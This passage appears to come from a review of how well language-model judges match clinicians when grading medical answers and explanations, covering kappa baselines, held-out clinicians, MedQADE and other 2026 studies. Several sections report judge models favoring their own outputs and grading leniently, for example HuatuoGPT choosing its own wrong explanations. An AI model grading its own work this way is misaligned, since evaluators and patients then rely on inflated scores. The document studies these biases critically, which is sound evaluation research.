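| First, 71 | Missed that a thyroid cancer was low risk | 2 | 4 |
| First, 75 | Missed the biochemical profile that the question turned on | 2 | 3 |
| First, 94 | Some truth, but missed the most common genetic change in children | 3 | 4 |
| Second, 27 | Wrong about hormone levels given in the question | 2 | 4 |
| Second, 34 | Chose an unhelpful test and misstated some physiology | 2 | 4 |
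| Second, 49 | Misread thyroid results | 2 | 4 |
| Second, 94 | Failed to recall a fact | 2 | 4 |

The specialist's ratings averaged 3.1 for the eight explanations from the first prompt and 2 for the four from the second. The model's agreement scores for the same two groups averaged 3.8 and 4. The model's score was higher than the specialist's in nine cases and equal in three. D'Amario and colleagues describe the model as the more lenient grader.

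The model's scores also barely varied. The model gave a 4 to all three explanations that the specialist rated 4 and to five of the six that the specialist rated 2. The correlation between the two columns is 0.21, and it depends entirely on item 75. An evaluator could not have used these agreement scores to find the explanations with the worst reasoning.

The gap between the averages is harder to interpret because the two scales measure different things. They also start at different points, so a 2 is a quarter of the way up the specialist's scale but two fifths of the way up the model's. Rescaling would fix the difference in starting points, but the specialist would still be rating the quality of one explanation and the model how far two explanations agreed. An answer can differ from the reference and still be reasonable. On item 36, the specialist wrote of one such answer, "honestly I would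 consider doing this as well." An explanation can also share most of the reference's facts but reason badly from them, so a 4 from the model next to a 2 from the specialist is not necessarily an error.

There is better evidence, independent of the specialist, that the model was too lenient. The model had answered all twelve items wrongly, so the two explanations in every pair supported different answers. CGBench would count different conclusions from the same evidence as a non-match, but HuatuoGPT's average scores for these pairs ran from 3 to 4. On item 71 it wrote that the two explanations "share significant relevance", although they disagreed about how aggressively to treat the cancer. The prompt may partly explain the high scores, because it did not define agreement and two explanations of the same case have much background in common.

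The prompt also asked the model to state its choice before its agreement score, so a model that had just called its own explanation better may have adjusted the score to fit. D'Amario and colleagues noticed that agreement scores were mostly high when HuatuoGPT rejected the expert's text in both orders and more varied when it chose that text in both. They suggest that the scores were high because the model missed subtle differences between the explanations, but they call the analysis speculative because the sample is small. Asking the two questions in separate prompts would show whether the choice influences the score.

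The ratings have other limits. They come from one specialist, so there is no clinician baseline, and the comments show that the specialist knew the examination's answers. The twelve explanations cover only ten items, because items 27 and 94 appear under both prompts. All twelve come from cases in which HuatuoGPT had rejected the expert's text. The specialist did not rate the explanations from the 48 comparisons in which the model chose the expert's text both times. Lower ratings for those explanations would have suggested that the model could recognize its worst reasoning.

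Item 94 may not belong among the twelve. Under the second prompt, in one of the two orders, the model first called the examination's answer the strongest candidate, then chose its own explanation. If that reply counted as a choice of the expert's text, the item would be a flip. The full comment on the model's explanation also looks like a copying error, because it is identical to the comment for item 49, which is about thyroid results, while item 94 is about the genetics of a thyroid cancer. However, the rating of 2 appears in two places in the paper, and the shorter summary, a failure of recall, does fit the item.

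### Self-preference or not knowing the answer

HuatuoGPT chose the expert's text in about two thirds of its votes, so it did not favor its own explanations overall. It chose its own in the remaining third, even though they supported wrong answers. D'Amario and colleagues call this self-assessment bias. But a choice is evidence of self-preference only if it depends on who wrote the text, and the experiment could not test that.

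If a model attributes the high potassium of the girl with adrenal insufficiency to a lack of cortisol, it will probably reject the expert's explanation because the explanation contradicts that. It would probably do the same if a different model had written the flawed explanation. Restricting the analysis to wrong answers makes this problem unavoidable, since the model had already chosen a different answer from the expert's on every item.

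Some of these wrong answers were very stable. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked HuatuoGPT each question ten times at a temperature of 0.3. It chose the same option all ten times on 25 items, and 11 of those answers were wrong. At a temperature of 1.0, it was still wrong all ten times on four items. Diabetica-7B, another of the six models, gave the same wrong answer ten times on 16 items at the lower temperature, more than the 13 on which it was consistently right. A model that repeatedly gives the same wrong answer could reject the expert's text because it contradicts that answer, regardless of who wrote it.

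The specialist gave three of the twelve preferred explanations a score of 4, so the model may also have chosen its own text on those items because it was clinically defensible. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate from harmful self-preference. Every vote for the model's own text was harmful when measured against the examination's answers, but a clinician might excuse a few of them.

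The study had no control in which HuatuoGPT compared the expert's explanation with another model's explanation for the same wrong answer. HuatuoGPT chose its own explanation in about 33% of its usable votes. If it had chosen the other model's explanation in 33% of votes too, there would be no evidence of self-preference. If it had chosen that explanation in only 20%, the difference of 13 percentage points would suggest a preference for its own text. The researchers may already have had suitable explanations, because six models had answered the same items and some of them probably made the same mistakes.

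*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) applied a similar control to earlier findings by comparing how a judge voted on its own answers with how it voted on another model's. Only 51% of the examples remained statistically significant, but they accounted for about 90% of the total self-preference measured. Not knowing the answer therefore explained many individual cases but only a small part of the overall effect.

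A judge may prefer its own text, even over a third model's, because the style is familiar. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) studied this in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* using perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict a text. Their results suggest that judges favored text with low perplexity whether or not they had written it. A model can usually predict its own writing easily, but an endocrinologist's may be harder to predict. Researchers could test for this effect by rewriting the expert's explanation in the model's style, without changing the medical content, and repeating the comparison.

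Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used a different design with eight more recent models. They compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the ranks other models gave that answer. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places better than other models did. This comparison holds answer quality constant, but it does not entirely separate self-preference from not knowing the correct answer. A model that made a mistake in its answer may rank that answer higher than other models do because it does not recognize the mistake.

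### An abandoned grader and a change of computer

D'Amario and colleagues planned to have GPT-4o read the models' examination answers and record which option each had chosen, but gave up because its responses were inconsistent. Three reviewers without medical training did the work instead, taking about an hour for each set of 91 answers, and consulted two clinicians on unclear cases. Identifying the chosen option is usually easier than judging whether two explanations agree, so this result is discouraging for automated grading. But the researchers do not report how often GPT-4o was inconsistent, and some answers were so garbled that people also found them hard to classify. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so its failure is weak evidence about how current models would perform as graders.

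The researchers also ran the first examination prompt on a second computer with a newer version of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its graphics processors. Many answers changed, even though the models and prompts were the same and there was still no random sampling.

| Model | Same answer on both computers | Change in number correct |
|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 60% | +4 |
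| Diabetica-o1 | 63% | −2 |
| Diabetica-7B | 75% | +1 |
| Meditron3-8B | 45% | +1 |

Computers can round numbers or order calculations slightly differently. When two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterward may then differ. In the paper's example, the same model, run in two ways within one software library, gave two answers about a small child with bowed legs. Both began with the same words, but one chose hypochondroplasia, a genetic bone disorder, and the other chose severe vitamin D deficiency.

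D'Amario and colleagues attribute the changes in the table mainly to the CUDA version. But the second computer also had a different graphics processor, an RTX 5090 instead of an L40S, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the hardware.

The reported significance tests are also doubtful. The researchers used the Stuart–Maxwell test, which compares how often a model chose each option overall, and report *p*-values below 0.0001 for all four models. They also report a *p*-value below 0.0001 for HuatuoGPT after rewording the prompt, but its totals for options A to E barely changed, from 19, 24, 23, 13 and 12 to 21, 19, 22, 17 and 12. If the 33 answers that changed were spread evenly across the options, the *p*-value would be about 0.6. The share of identical answers is better evidence of instability, because changes on individual items can cancel out in the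 totals.

The researchers did not use the second computer to repeat the comparisons with the expert's text, so it is unknown how many of HuatuoGPT's choices would have changed. An evaluator who validates a judge on one computer and then grades explanations on another should repeat at least part of the validation on the second.

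## Measuring how closely the judge matches clinicians

Some of the checks described so far were too small to show whether a judge could take over part of a clinician's grading. In the pediatric endocrinology study, one specialist rated twelve explanations. CGBench's reviewers checked 40 but did not measure how well they agreed. In a full validation study, several clinicians and the judge grade the same items independently. In studies from 2026, kappas ranged from about zero to 0.85, depending heavily on what the raters graded.

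### Designing a validation study

The sample should come from the kind of explanations that the judge will later grade, including borderline ones, and it needs enough bad explanations to measure specificity. If the true specificity is 90%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points takes about

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138 non-matches

If one explanation in five is a non-match, the researchers need about 690 explanations. They can use fewer by adding suspected non-matches, but kappa and raw agreement then apply only to that mixture.

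At least three clinicians should grade each item, or each item in a shared core, because two graders who disagree leave no majority. They should know the field, and preferably none of them should have written the references. They should not see the judge's verdicts, each other's verdicts or the name of the model that wrote each text. They also need the same instructions and information as the judge. Otherwise a disagreement may only reflect a difference in what they were given, such as the patient's age.

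Researchers should settle the judge's prompt on separate material before validation starts, which the CGBench team did not do. For yes-or-no verdicts, they can report kappa with sensitivity and specificity. For scales, weighted kappa is more suitable because it treats a three-point disagreement as more serious than a one-point disagreement. Confidence intervals should account for related items, since answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

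### The held-out clinician

Researchers usually compare the judge with the majority verdict of a panel of clinicians. Measuring that result against the average agreement between pairs of clinicians makes the judge look better than it is.

Suppose half of a set of explanations are true matches, and each of ten clinicians independently gives the right verdict 90% of the time. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. The majority of nine such clinicians is wrong less than 0.1% of the time, so a single clinician agrees with it about 90% of the time. The table also includes a judge that is right 85% of the time.

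| Comparison | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One clinician with another | 82% | 0.64 |
| One clinician with the majority of the other nine | 90% | 0.80 |
| Judge with the majority | 85% | 0.70 |

The judge makes 50% more mistakes than each clinician, yet its kappa with the clinicians' majority is higher than the kappa between two clinicians. This is because both clinicians' errors lower the kappa between them, while nearly all the errors in the comparison with the majority come from the judge.

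The fair baseline for the judge is how often a single clinician agrees with the other clinicians. To measure this, researchers hold out one clinician, compare that person's verdicts with the majority verdicts of the rest, repeat this for every clinician and average the results.

### MedQADE: ten physicians and nine judges

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) used this baseline in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*. Their benchmark, MedQADE, contains 3,800 questions from flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for a state examination. Each question has one gap, which five language models filled with a word or a short technical term. On four fifths of the questions, no model had reproduced the flashcard's answer exactly, so the set contains many wrong or differently worded answers.

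In MedQADE, physicians marked each answer correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to decide. They could see the flashcard's answer but were told it was only for orientation. MedQADE therefore tests judgments of correctness made with a reference in view, which is slightly different from testing agreement with the reference.

All ten physicians rated the answers to the same 200 questions, 1,000 answers in total. Two physicians rated the answers to each of the other 3,600 questions, and the tenth physician added ratings where those two had left an answer without a majority. The shared questions allow the physicians' reliability to be measured without collecting ten ratings for every answer. Nine judges rated every answer under the same criteria. The table gives results for the shared questions.

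| Rater | Compared with | Kappa | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One physician | Another physician | 0.612 | 84.1% |
| Held-out physician | Majority of the other nine | 0.709 | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Majority of all ten | 0.694 | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Majority of all ten | 0.616 | 84.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Majority of all ten | 0.595 | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Majority of all ten | 0.444 | 78.8% |
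| Gemma 3 4B | Majority of all ten | 0.327 | 69.2% |

GPT-5.4 Mini would appear to match a physician, and Gemini 3 Flash to beat one, if they were measured against pairs of physicians. But GPT-5.4 Mini is 0.09 behind the held-out physician, and only Gemini 3 Flash comes close. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini 3 Flash is 0.619 to 0.754, so the model could be slightly better than a typical physician or clearly worse. Philipp and colleagues do not claim that it is equivalent to one.

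On 21 of the 1,000 shared answers, the physicians reached no majority. The researchers left these answers out when they scored the judges but included them when they scored each held-out physician against the others, which lowers the physicians' baseline. If ten physicians split five to five, removing any one of them leaves a five-to-four majority against that person, so every physician gets a disagreement. Without these answers, the physicians' raw agreement would be roughly 88.3 / 97.9, or 90%.

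Abstentions probably raise the physicians' figure, because the researchers excluded them from every comparison and physicians abstained more often on hard questions. The physicians' scores therefore cover somewhat easier material, while Gemini 3 Flash answered every question. Readers can't tell from the published totals which effect is larger.

Eight of the ten physicians list a neurology department as their affiliation, but the examination covers medicine broadly. Specialists grading only questions in their own fields might agree more closely, which would set a higher baseline.

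The researchers also searched for the best combination of judges. A majority vote of five models reached a kappa of 0.695, compared with 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone. That gain is probably overstated, because they chose the combination using the same 200 questions they used to score it.

### Self-preference in MedQADE

All five models that wrote answers also served as judges, so Philipp and colleagues could test whether each one favored its own work. They scored every verdict 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and then calculated

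self-preference = average of (judge's score − average score from judges outside its model family)

over all the answers that the judge had written. If a judge accepts one of its own answers and three of six outside judges accept it too, that answer contributes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Because everyone scores the same answers, a judge does not appear biased just because it writes good ones.

Four of the five judges accepted their own answers more often than outside judges did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, accepted its own answers less often, by 4 points. Judges also favored answers by other models in their family in five of six comparisons, by 4 to 12 points. Errors of this size could change a ranking, since the two most accurate models in the benchmark were only 9 points apart by the physicians' verdicts.

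However, the measure does not separate self-preference from general leniency. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of its own answers and outside judges accept 58% of them, a difference of 12 points. If the same judge accepts 50% of other families' answers and the other judges accept 40% of those, general leniency accounts for 10 of the 12 points, and only 2 are specific to its own answers. Subtracting the second difference from the first would correct for this. Researchers could also use the physicians' verdicts to compare how often each judge wrongly accepts its own answers and other models' answers.

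The measure also cannot distinguish between preferring familiar text and not knowing the right answer. The pediatric endocrinology study has the same problem.

### Abstention

Physicians abstained more as questions got harder. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest, and a quarter of the physicians abstained on more than 41% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two judges that matched the physicians most closely, never abstained in 19,000 verdicts each. Five other judges abstained at most 0.51% of the time.

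The weakest judges abstained most often, but their abstention rates had little relation to question difficulty. Qwen3-4B abstained on 4.9% of answers to the easiest questions and 3.6% of answers to the hardest. GPT-5 Nano's abstention rate rose with difficulty, but only from 0.08% to 1.4%.

The prompt may have discouraged the judges from abstaining. It described each judge as a medically knowledgeable person with experience grading examinations, then allowed it to abstain only if it lacked the necessary expertise. The researchers also ran the judges with little or no reasoning before the verdict. Asking the judges how likely their verdicts were to be wrong might have produced a more useful signal. An evaluator could not have used the best judges' abstentions to decide which answers a physician should check.

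### What one-word answers leave out

MedQADE cannot show how well a judge grades reasoning, because its answers contain no reasoning. The flawed candidate in the girl's case would pass, since it names the right disease. The judge also doesn't have to search a long text, match steps or weigh partial agreement.

Clinicians would probably also find full explanations harder to grade. Even when grading one-word answers with the flashcard's solution in front of them, two physicians disagreed on about one answer in six. Both the judge's kappa and the clinician baseline could be lower for explanations, and MedQADE doesn't show which would drop more.

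### A jury that graded diagnoses and reasoning

*Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) came closer to grading full explanations. Panels of two specialists reviewed 300 cases from South African public hospitals, agreed on a diagnosis and a differential diagnosis (the list of plausible alternatives) for each, and wrote down their reasoning. They then scored a language model's work on each case from 1 to 5 for the diagnosis, the differential, the clinical reasoning and patient safety. They also scored 30 diagnoses by hospital doctors, for 330 in all.

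Three models, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, served as a jury, and their scores were averaged. Each model received the panel's diagnoses and reasoning as the reference. A second set of expert panels rescored 30 of the model diagnoses using the same information as the jury. The researchers compared the scores from the jury and the second panels with those from the first panels, so the second panels provide the clinician baseline.

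The table gives Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings and so ignores any constant difference in strictness.

| Score | Jury with first panels | Second panels with first panels | How far the jury scored below the first panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.9 points |
| Differential | 0.52 | 0.11 | 1.3 points |
| Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 | 1.0 points |
| Safety | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.9 points |

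The second panels' figures are imprecise because they come from only 30 diagnoses. For reasoning, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.11 to 0.61. Rouillard and colleagues also compared the jury with the second panels on the same 30 diagnoses. The jury's reasoning rankings were still closer to the first panels' than the second panels' were in 99.7% of random resamples. For diagnosis, the jury's rankings were closer in 76%.

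This is strong evidence that a judge with an expert reference can rank explanations at least as consistently as another clinician who has the same material. But the second panels, unlike the first, had not seen the full cases. Clinicians with the full cases might have agreed more closely.

The jury was also much stricter than the panels. The researchers corrected this with isotonic regression, which replaces each raw score with the score that panels typically gave in such cases, without turning a higher raw score into a lower corrected one. They fitted the correction on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, in rotation. The average difference disappeared, and weighted kappa for reasoning rose from 0.40 to 0.50. The jury's reasoning scores still differed from the panels' by about one point on the five-point scale (root mean square error).

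Rouillard and colleagues report that the corrected jury matched or beat the second panels on every measure. However, the correction was fitted to hundreds of examples of the first panels' scoring, and the second panels had no such examples to learn from, so the ranking results before correction are the fairer test.

Among diagnoses that the first panels had considered dangerous, the jury gave a safety score at least three points higher in 4.2% of cases, compared with 16.7% for the second panels. This is weak evidence that the jury is safer, because the second panels' rate comes from at most two errors, and a jury that scores nearly everything a point lower will rarely rate a dangerous diagnosis far too high. Its strictness also causes more false alarms.

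Some of the jury's apparent errors came from missing information or from mistakes by the panel. In one case, the panel judged stroke risk partly by the patient's age, which the researchers had not given to the jury. In another, the panel marked down a model for omitting tuberculosis, although the model had included it.

Unlike Philipp and colleagues, Rouillard and colleagues found no clear self-preference. On average, jury members scored diagnoses from their own provider's models at most 0.04 points higher on the five-point scale, and every confidence interval included zero. Their analysis adjusted for each judge's overall strictness, while the MedQADE measure does not. The jury also had a detailed reference, which may have made the scores depend less on each judge's own preferences.

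### Judges for patient questions and clinical summaries

*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest kappa of these studies. The judge graded 1,285 replies from an AI assistant to 112 surgical patients at the Mayo Clinic. Two physicians classified each reply independently, then discussed any disagreements, with a third physician if necessary. The judge's kappa with the final verdicts was 0.85 across four categories. On the simpler question of whether a reply was correct, its sensitivity was 94.6% and its specificity 90.2%.

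Much of this success came from the study's design. The researchers prompted the judge to follow the physicians' procedure, deciding first whether the question was within the assistant's scope and then whether the reply was right. The prompt also included rules for borderline cases and excerpts from approved clinical guidance. The researchers refined it on 132 simulated questions and then left it unchanged for the real ones. The sample also contained 357 incorrect replies, enough to estimate specificity to within about 3 percentage points.

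Those 3 points are probably too optimistic, because the analysis treated exchanges as independent even though each patient contributed more than eleven on average. The main results do not compare any single physician with a consensus of others, so it is unclear whether a physician would score above or below 0.85. The judge was the same model as the assistant, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the two may miss the same errors. The judge did not seem lenient overall. It rejected 50 replies that physicians had accepted, half of them for being incomplete or too vague, and accepted 35 that physicians had rejected.

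Croxford and colleagues validated a judge for summaries of patients' records in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (2025). The judge used PDSQI-9, a nine-item rubric covering qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness and organization. According to *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), the rubric's developers created it because older instruments did not suit text written by language models, and they tested it on summaries of real records.

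The main measure was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the summaries rather than differences between raters. An ICC of 1 means perfect agreement. Genovese and colleagues report that the best judge, o3-mini, had an ICC of 0.818 (95% confidence interval 0.772 to 0.854) and a median difference of zero from the experts' scores. Adding example gradings to the prompt made some judges, including GPT-4o, worse.

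Collaco and colleagues also note that, in the same work, adding the judge to the human raters or substituting it for one of them did not significantly change the rubric's reliability. This is reassuring, but it is a less demanding test than a held-out comparison, since one mediocre rater among several good ones may barely affect the group's reliability. They also cite a jury that checked facts in clinical summaries. Its agreement with a panel of physicians reached a kappa of about 0.81, and it passed a formal test for being no worse than a single human evaluator.

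### When clinicians barely agree

A judge cannot closely match each clinician if the clinicians disagree with one another. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides an extreme example. It compares two methods of explaining a computer's prediction that an intensive care patient would live or die. The new method groups measurements into named concepts, such as worsening kidney injury, and the older one lists the most influential individual measurements. A language model turned each method's output into a short clinical explanation.

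Four specialists, each with at least ten years of experience, and GPT-4o compared 50 pairs of these explanations without an expert reference. The last two columns show in how many pairs the new method won, the older one won, or the two tied.

| Question | Kappa among clinicians | Kappa between clinicians and judge | Clinicians' majority: new, old, tie | Judge: new, old, tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
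| Which better identifies clinical concepts? | 0.04 | −0.03 | 39, 4, 7 | 33, 15, 2 |
| Which is more useful for deciding what to do next? | 0.18 | −0.01 | 23, 9, 18 | 32, 18, 0 |
| Which is more faithful to the method's findings? | −0.06 | 0.08 | 4, 4, 42 | 15, 11, 24 |

On individual pairs, the clinicians agreed with one another and with the judge little more than expected by chance. But the clinicians' majority votes and the judge both favored the new method on the first two questions.

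These results are compatible. Suppose two raters each prefer the new method on 70% of pairs, but choose independently of each other. They would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs, the rate expected by chance, so their kappa would be 0. Both would still conclude that the new method is better. A judge like this could help compare two methods over many cases, but its verdict on any one pair would barely help predict a particular clinician's choice.

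Yeo and colleagues attribute the low kappas partly to clinicians using ties differently. On faithfulness, one clinician called a tie on 45 of the 50 pairs and another never did. Yeo and colleagues also note that when two clinicians both chose a winner on the first question, they agreed 68% of the time. But most clinicians strongly favored the new method on that question, and given their individual totals, chance alone would produce about 64% agreement. Ties therefore explain only part of the disagreement.

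The judge and the clinicians may both have preferred the new method overall because its output included names and descriptions of the concepts. When the researchers removed these, the judge's preference on the first question almost vanished, at 24 to 23. The clinicians did not repeat the comparison without them, so it is unknown whether the names and descriptions had also influenced their preference.

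### Which tasks produce close agreement

In their review of healthcare studies, Li and colleagues collected the results of those that had compared judges with human experts.

| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

These figures may overstate agreement, since researchers whose judge performed badly have less reason to publish the comparison. They also depend on how agreement is defined. Matching at least one expert is an easier test than matching the majority, because almost any verdict will match someone's when experts disagree. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority on only 51%.

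Narrow questions with explicit criteria tend to produce the closest agreement. One judge reached 89% agreement when it checked individual statements from hospital narratives against patients' records. In a test modeled on clinical skills examinations, GPT-4's scores for information gathering had a correlation of 0.92 with experts' scores. Agreement was weaker for mental health counseling, where raters assess qualities such as empathy. It was 73% in one study, and in another, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.48 with experts' scores.

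Agreement can be low even on a narrow question if the categories are too similar. The lowest raw agreement in the review, 66%, came from a task in which the judge classified pairs of biomedical terms as equivalent, broader or narrower, or unrelated. A judge that does well on ordinary material may also do poorly on difficult material. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked medical concepts, but 0.24 after researchers had altered the concepts.

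Giving the judge the relevant evidence seems to help it match clinicians, although the studies of patient questions and hospital diagnoses did not test the same judges without it. Matching clinicians is also easier when the answers differ widely in quality. MedQADE's best model answered 66% of questions correctly and its worst 18%, so many verdicts were easy, while the pairs in Yeo and colleagues' study were often nearly equal in quality. Clear criteria also make clinicians agree more closely with one another, so a high kappa for the judge on such a task may still be below the clinician baseline.

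For clinical explanations, these results favor asking the judge whether the candidate explanation supports each step of an expert's reference, rather than asking for one verdict on the candidate's overall quality. Each question is narrow, the evidence is in the prompt, and clinicians can decide in advance what counts as support.

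## Errors that a high average agreement can hide

Kappa, raw agreement and correlation each summarize a judge's errors in one number, which does not show where the errors occur. Suppose clinicians accept 70 of 100 explanations by model A and 62 of 100 by model B. One judge wrongly accepts five explanations and wrongly rejects five from each model, so it also accepts 70 and 62. A second judge grades model A perfectly but wrongly accepts 20 of model B's bad explanations, so it accepts 70 and 82. Both judges agree with the clinicians on 180 of the 200 explanations, or 90%, but the second wrongly ranks model B above model A.

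Errors can also be concentrated in one criterion, one type of case or one writing style. Detecting each pattern requires a different analysis.

### Wrong rankings

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models rank medical AI systems as physicians do. The researchers released a benchmark, Real-POCQi, of 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians. OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the questions. In 1,156 blinded comparisons on questions in their own specialty, 149 US physicians chose the better of two answers on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs without a reference answer.

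The researchers scored each system by its win difference, the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. The physicians placed OpenEvidence first and GPT-5.5 last on all five qualities. The judges mostly agreed on the winner but not on the rest of the ranking.

| Judge | Kendall's tau with physicians | Pairs of systems in the physicians' order, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 22 |
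| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27 | 19 |
| All three combined | −0.07 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.20 | 12 |

Four systems form only six pairs. Tau is the number of pairs that the judge orders as the physicians did, minus the number it reverses, divided by six. The published figures are averages, and their values are consistent with averaging over the five qualities, or 30 pairs in all. The last column converts the figures back into numbers of pairs, assuming they were averaged this way.

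If a judge picks the same winner as the physicians on a quality, it gets at least three of the six pairs right, so its tau for that quality cannot be negative. GPT-5.5's average tau is negative, so it must have picked a different winner on at least one quality. Feng and colleagues attribute its low correlation to self-preference, which was strongest on accuracy and clinical usefulness. But if GPT-5.5 had only moved itself from last place to first, it would have reversed three pairs and scored 0, so it must also have ordered some of the other systems differently than the physicians did.

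With so few systems, chance has a large effect. For random orders of four systems, tau has a standard deviation of 0.49, or 0.22 when averaged over five independent qualities. The five qualities here are related, so the true standard deviation of the average is larger. Only Gemini's result stands out from guessing, and even that is uncertain. The physicians' own order was also uncertain in the middle. On accuracy, Claude's win difference was −1.5 points and Gemini's was −2.1. A judge that swapped these two would lower its tau by a third of a point, even though the difference between them may not be real.

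Individual physicians often disagreed too. Their weighted kappas ranged from 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the qualities, and the kappa for ease of checking was 0.09. Averaging over many comparisons removes much of this noise, so the first and last places are fairly reliable.

The judges also exaggerated the differences between systems. The physicians called Claude and Gemini equally accurate in about 45% of their comparisons. The prompt may explain part of the exaggeration, because it told the judges to call a tie only when two answers were indistinguishable. The researchers also ran the judges with minimal reasoning, so the results may understate how well the same models could grade.

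The physicians' ranking is a debatable standard for the judges, though the judges and physicians saw the same answers. OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians, although none of the authors works for the company and the statistician did not know which system was which. Of 12,000 physicians invited, 1.8% responded. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was 34 points among its own users and 23 points among other physicians. Feng and colleagues also discuss a study in *Nature Medicine* that used different questions and 12 graders at one institution, and found general-purpose models better than OpenEvidence.

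An earlier study, *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues, 2025), adds little evidence of self-preference. GPT-4o ranked its own answers against those of two medical models from the company John Snow Labs, and its ratings differed markedly from the physicians'. Kocaman and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o favored its own answers, but they give no figure for the difference and write in one passage that it preferred the smaller medical model. The physicians barely agreed with one another about which answers were more factual (intraclass correlation between −0.10 and 0.14). John Snow Labs also ran the study, and its own models won.

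### Errors in one direction

In the German hospital audit by Pakull and colleagues, which found that judges' choices depended on the order of the texts, the judges also graded texts one at a time. Clinicians and six open-weight judges rated 105 summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports and 97 summaries of nursing records, using a five-point scale for most criteria. The researchers then examined what would have changed if GPT-OSS-120b, with example judgments in its prompt, had replaced the clinicians. It was one of the judges whose ratings were closest to the clinicians' ratings.

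The judge gave a different rating from the panel on 57.2% of decisions (95% confidence interval 48.5% to 64.8%). On most criteria the differences went mainly in one direction, whereas random differences would have gone up about as often as down. The table gives the average difference in points, with positive numbers where the judge rated higher than the panel.

| Criterion | Report summaries | Nursing summaries |
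|---|---|---|
| Succinct | +1.31 | |
| Comprehensible | +0.88 | +0.32 |
| Accurate | +0.66 | +0.56 |
| Useful | +0.54 | −0.21 |
| Organized | +0.29 | +0.53 |
| Cites its sources | | +0.49 |
| Thorough | −0.48 | −1.05 |
| Abstractive (synthesizes the notes) | | −0.99 |

The judge's average bias over the seven nursing criteria in the table is only −0.05 points, but it rated thoroughness a full point too low and accuracy half a point too high. Croxford and colleagues found a median difference of zero between their judge of English summaries and the experts, but that result could hide similar errors unless it holds for each criterion.

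The direction of the errors matters when developers use the scores to improve a model. This judge scored the summaries as more succinct and less thorough than the clinicians did, so a developer who relied on its scores would make the summaries longer. Clinicians short of time would probably find the new summaries worse. Overrating accuracy is more dangerous, because it can let factual errors into patients' records.

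The judge overrated usefulness in the report summaries and underrated it in the nursing summaries, so a developer could not correct the bias with one fixed adjustment for each criterion.

The audit's overall agreement figures give little hint of these problems. Pakull and colleagues used Gwet's coefficient, an alternative to kappa that is less affected when most ratings are alike. Across judges and prompts, it ranged from 0.62 to 0.87 for the report summaries and from 0.69 to 0.86 for the nursing summaries, which counts as substantial or almost perfect agreement. For ratings on a scale, the coefficient gives partial credit to near misses:

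credit = 1 − (difference / 4)²

A rating that is one point off gets 0.94 credit, and one that is two points off gets 0.75. Suppose the clinicians give every summary a 4 and the judge gives every summary a 5. The weighted agreement is 0.94 and chance agreement is 0.47 under the formula, so the coefficient is (0.94 − 0.47) / (1 − 0.47), or about 0.88. That counts as almost perfect agreement, even though none of the judge's ratings are correct.

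The audit does not report how often one clinician's rating would differ from the panel's, so the 57.2% cannot be compared directly with a human rate. The average size of the errors allows a rougher comparison. On the report summaries, every judge's average error relative to the panel's median rating was larger than the clinicians' benchmark of 0.53 points. On the nursing summaries, where the benchmark was 0.82 points, most judges did about as well as the clinicians.

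*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five judges with clinicians in which the best judge reproduced the human ratings on only some of eleven criteria. It recommends validating a judge separately on each criterion.

### Errors on clear cases

A judge may disagree with a divided panel because the case is hard, but that doesn't explain disagreement with a unanimous one. Pakull and colleagues therefore sorted the texts by how much the clinicians agreed. In pointwise grading, the judges' ratings differed most from the clinicians' when the clinicians were unanimous.

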